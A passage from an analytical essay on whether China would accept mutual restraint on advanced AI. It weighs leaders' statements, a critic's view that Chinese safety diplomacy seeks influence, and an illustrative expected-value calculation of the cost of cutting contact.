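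A Chinese analyst trying to judge whether the United States would accept restraint could draw different conclusions from these accounts of Trump's position. Trump has little to offer in a deal if he rejects all robust regulation, but he might still accept American limits that matched Chinese ones if he objects only to global rules. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" at his meeting with Xi. The ministry did not describe any safety mechanism that the two leaders had agreed on.

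Bessent also sent a mixed message when he returned. He said competition would not affect the understanding on human involvement in military action. But AsiaOne reports that he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Chinese officials could take these statements as an offer of military restraint, a declaration of a race, or both.

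Xi's statement should barely change the official's 30% estimate, even though it sounds more favourable to restraint than Trump's. Calling for human control is very easy, and China would have every reason to do it even if it were racing. Trump's speech may be slightly more informative, because he gave up an easy chance to look cooperative in front of foreign leaders. But he may have been speaking mainly to voters and companies at home, and his administration had agreed to talks on AI risks two months earlier.

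### Safety diplomacy as a bid for influence

Some American analysts think Beijing talks about AI safety mainly to gain influence. Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence officer, argues in HSToday's *Beijing's Campaign to Define the AI Age* that China wants to persuade other governments that multilateral rules and state oversight of AI are responsible and that American export controls are protectionist.

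Varga finds this pattern in Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, the first keynote a Chinese head of state had given there. Xi first praised open-source AI and called for early warning systems, emergency response and human control, and then criticised countries for "overstretching" national security. A month before the speech, Washington had suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models, which gave Beijing a convenient example of how unreliable American technology could be.

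Technical standards could make such influence last. China's market regulator says Chinese bodies submitted 505 proposals to international standards organisations in 2025, in fields including AI and biotechnology. Varga fears that if global standards came to reflect Chinese assumptions about content control and state authority, buyers would treat American systems as the exception.

This is a reasonable interpretation of the speech and the standards work, but it does not settle whether China would accept restraint. A government can want influence and also fear losing control of AI. The United States, for example, promotes its technology abroad while worrying about how criminals will use it. Varga also has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells a product that detects harmful AI behaviour, including manipulation.

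His argument is most useful for deciding which evidence to discount. Conferences, speeches and training programmes win China friends whatever its plans for superintelligence, so Americans should treat them as weak evidence of restraint. Acts that reduce China's influence are stronger evidence. If Beijing admitted that a popular Chinese model had helped criminals shut down a hospital, developing countries might hesitate to buy Chinese AI, so Beijing would be unlikely to make the admission just to improve its image.

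### The cost if the rival would or would not have accepted restraint

What lost exchange costs the United States depends on a fact that it cannot observe directly:

| What is lost | If China would have accepted restraint | If it would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | Both sides repeat failed methods, and their testers have less practice in checking limits together | China races with weaker safeguards, but also gains less capability from American research |
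| Information about intentions | The United States may miss a deal and enter a race that neither side wanted | The United States has less warning of China's plans, but is less likely to fall for a pretence |

For the top row, the rule for sharing still favours passing on simple safeguards, even if China is racing.

Invented numbers illustrate the losses in the bottom row. Suppose the United States gains 3 units from mutual restraint and loses 2 if it holds back while China races. Offering restraint is then worthwhile only if the chance that China would accept is above 40%. An official who puts that chance at 30% makes no offer, but a cooperative act that requires sacrifice from China raises the estimate to 56%, and the official then makes the offer.

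If China would have accepted restraint, there was a 0.6 chance that an open channel would have revealed it. Closing the channel therefore costs an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If China would not have accepted, there was a 0.2 chance that a misleading act would have drawn the United States into holding back alone, so closing the channel saves 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Weighted by the official's initial belief, the result is

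(0.3 × 1.8) − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.54 − 0.28 = 0.26

Closing the channel is a net loss, even though the official thinks China will probably refuse. But this result depends heavily on how hard cooperation is to fake. If a racing China can imitate it with probability 0.5, seeing cooperation raises the official's belief that China is not racing only to 34%, and the official still makes no offer. Closing the channel then loses only the safety knowledge, since contact would not have changed the decision. The case for restricting contact is strongest when the cooperation on offer consists of declarations and conferences, and much weaker when foreign testers could check what a laboratory does.

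The first of these mistakes is also easier to discover than the second. If the United States holds back while China secretly races, a powerful Chinese model will eventually reveal the mistake. If the United States wrongly assumes that China would refuse a deal, no deal is made and nothing shows that one was possible. China may then start to race because it sees the United States racing, and officials in Washington will take this as proof that they were right about China.
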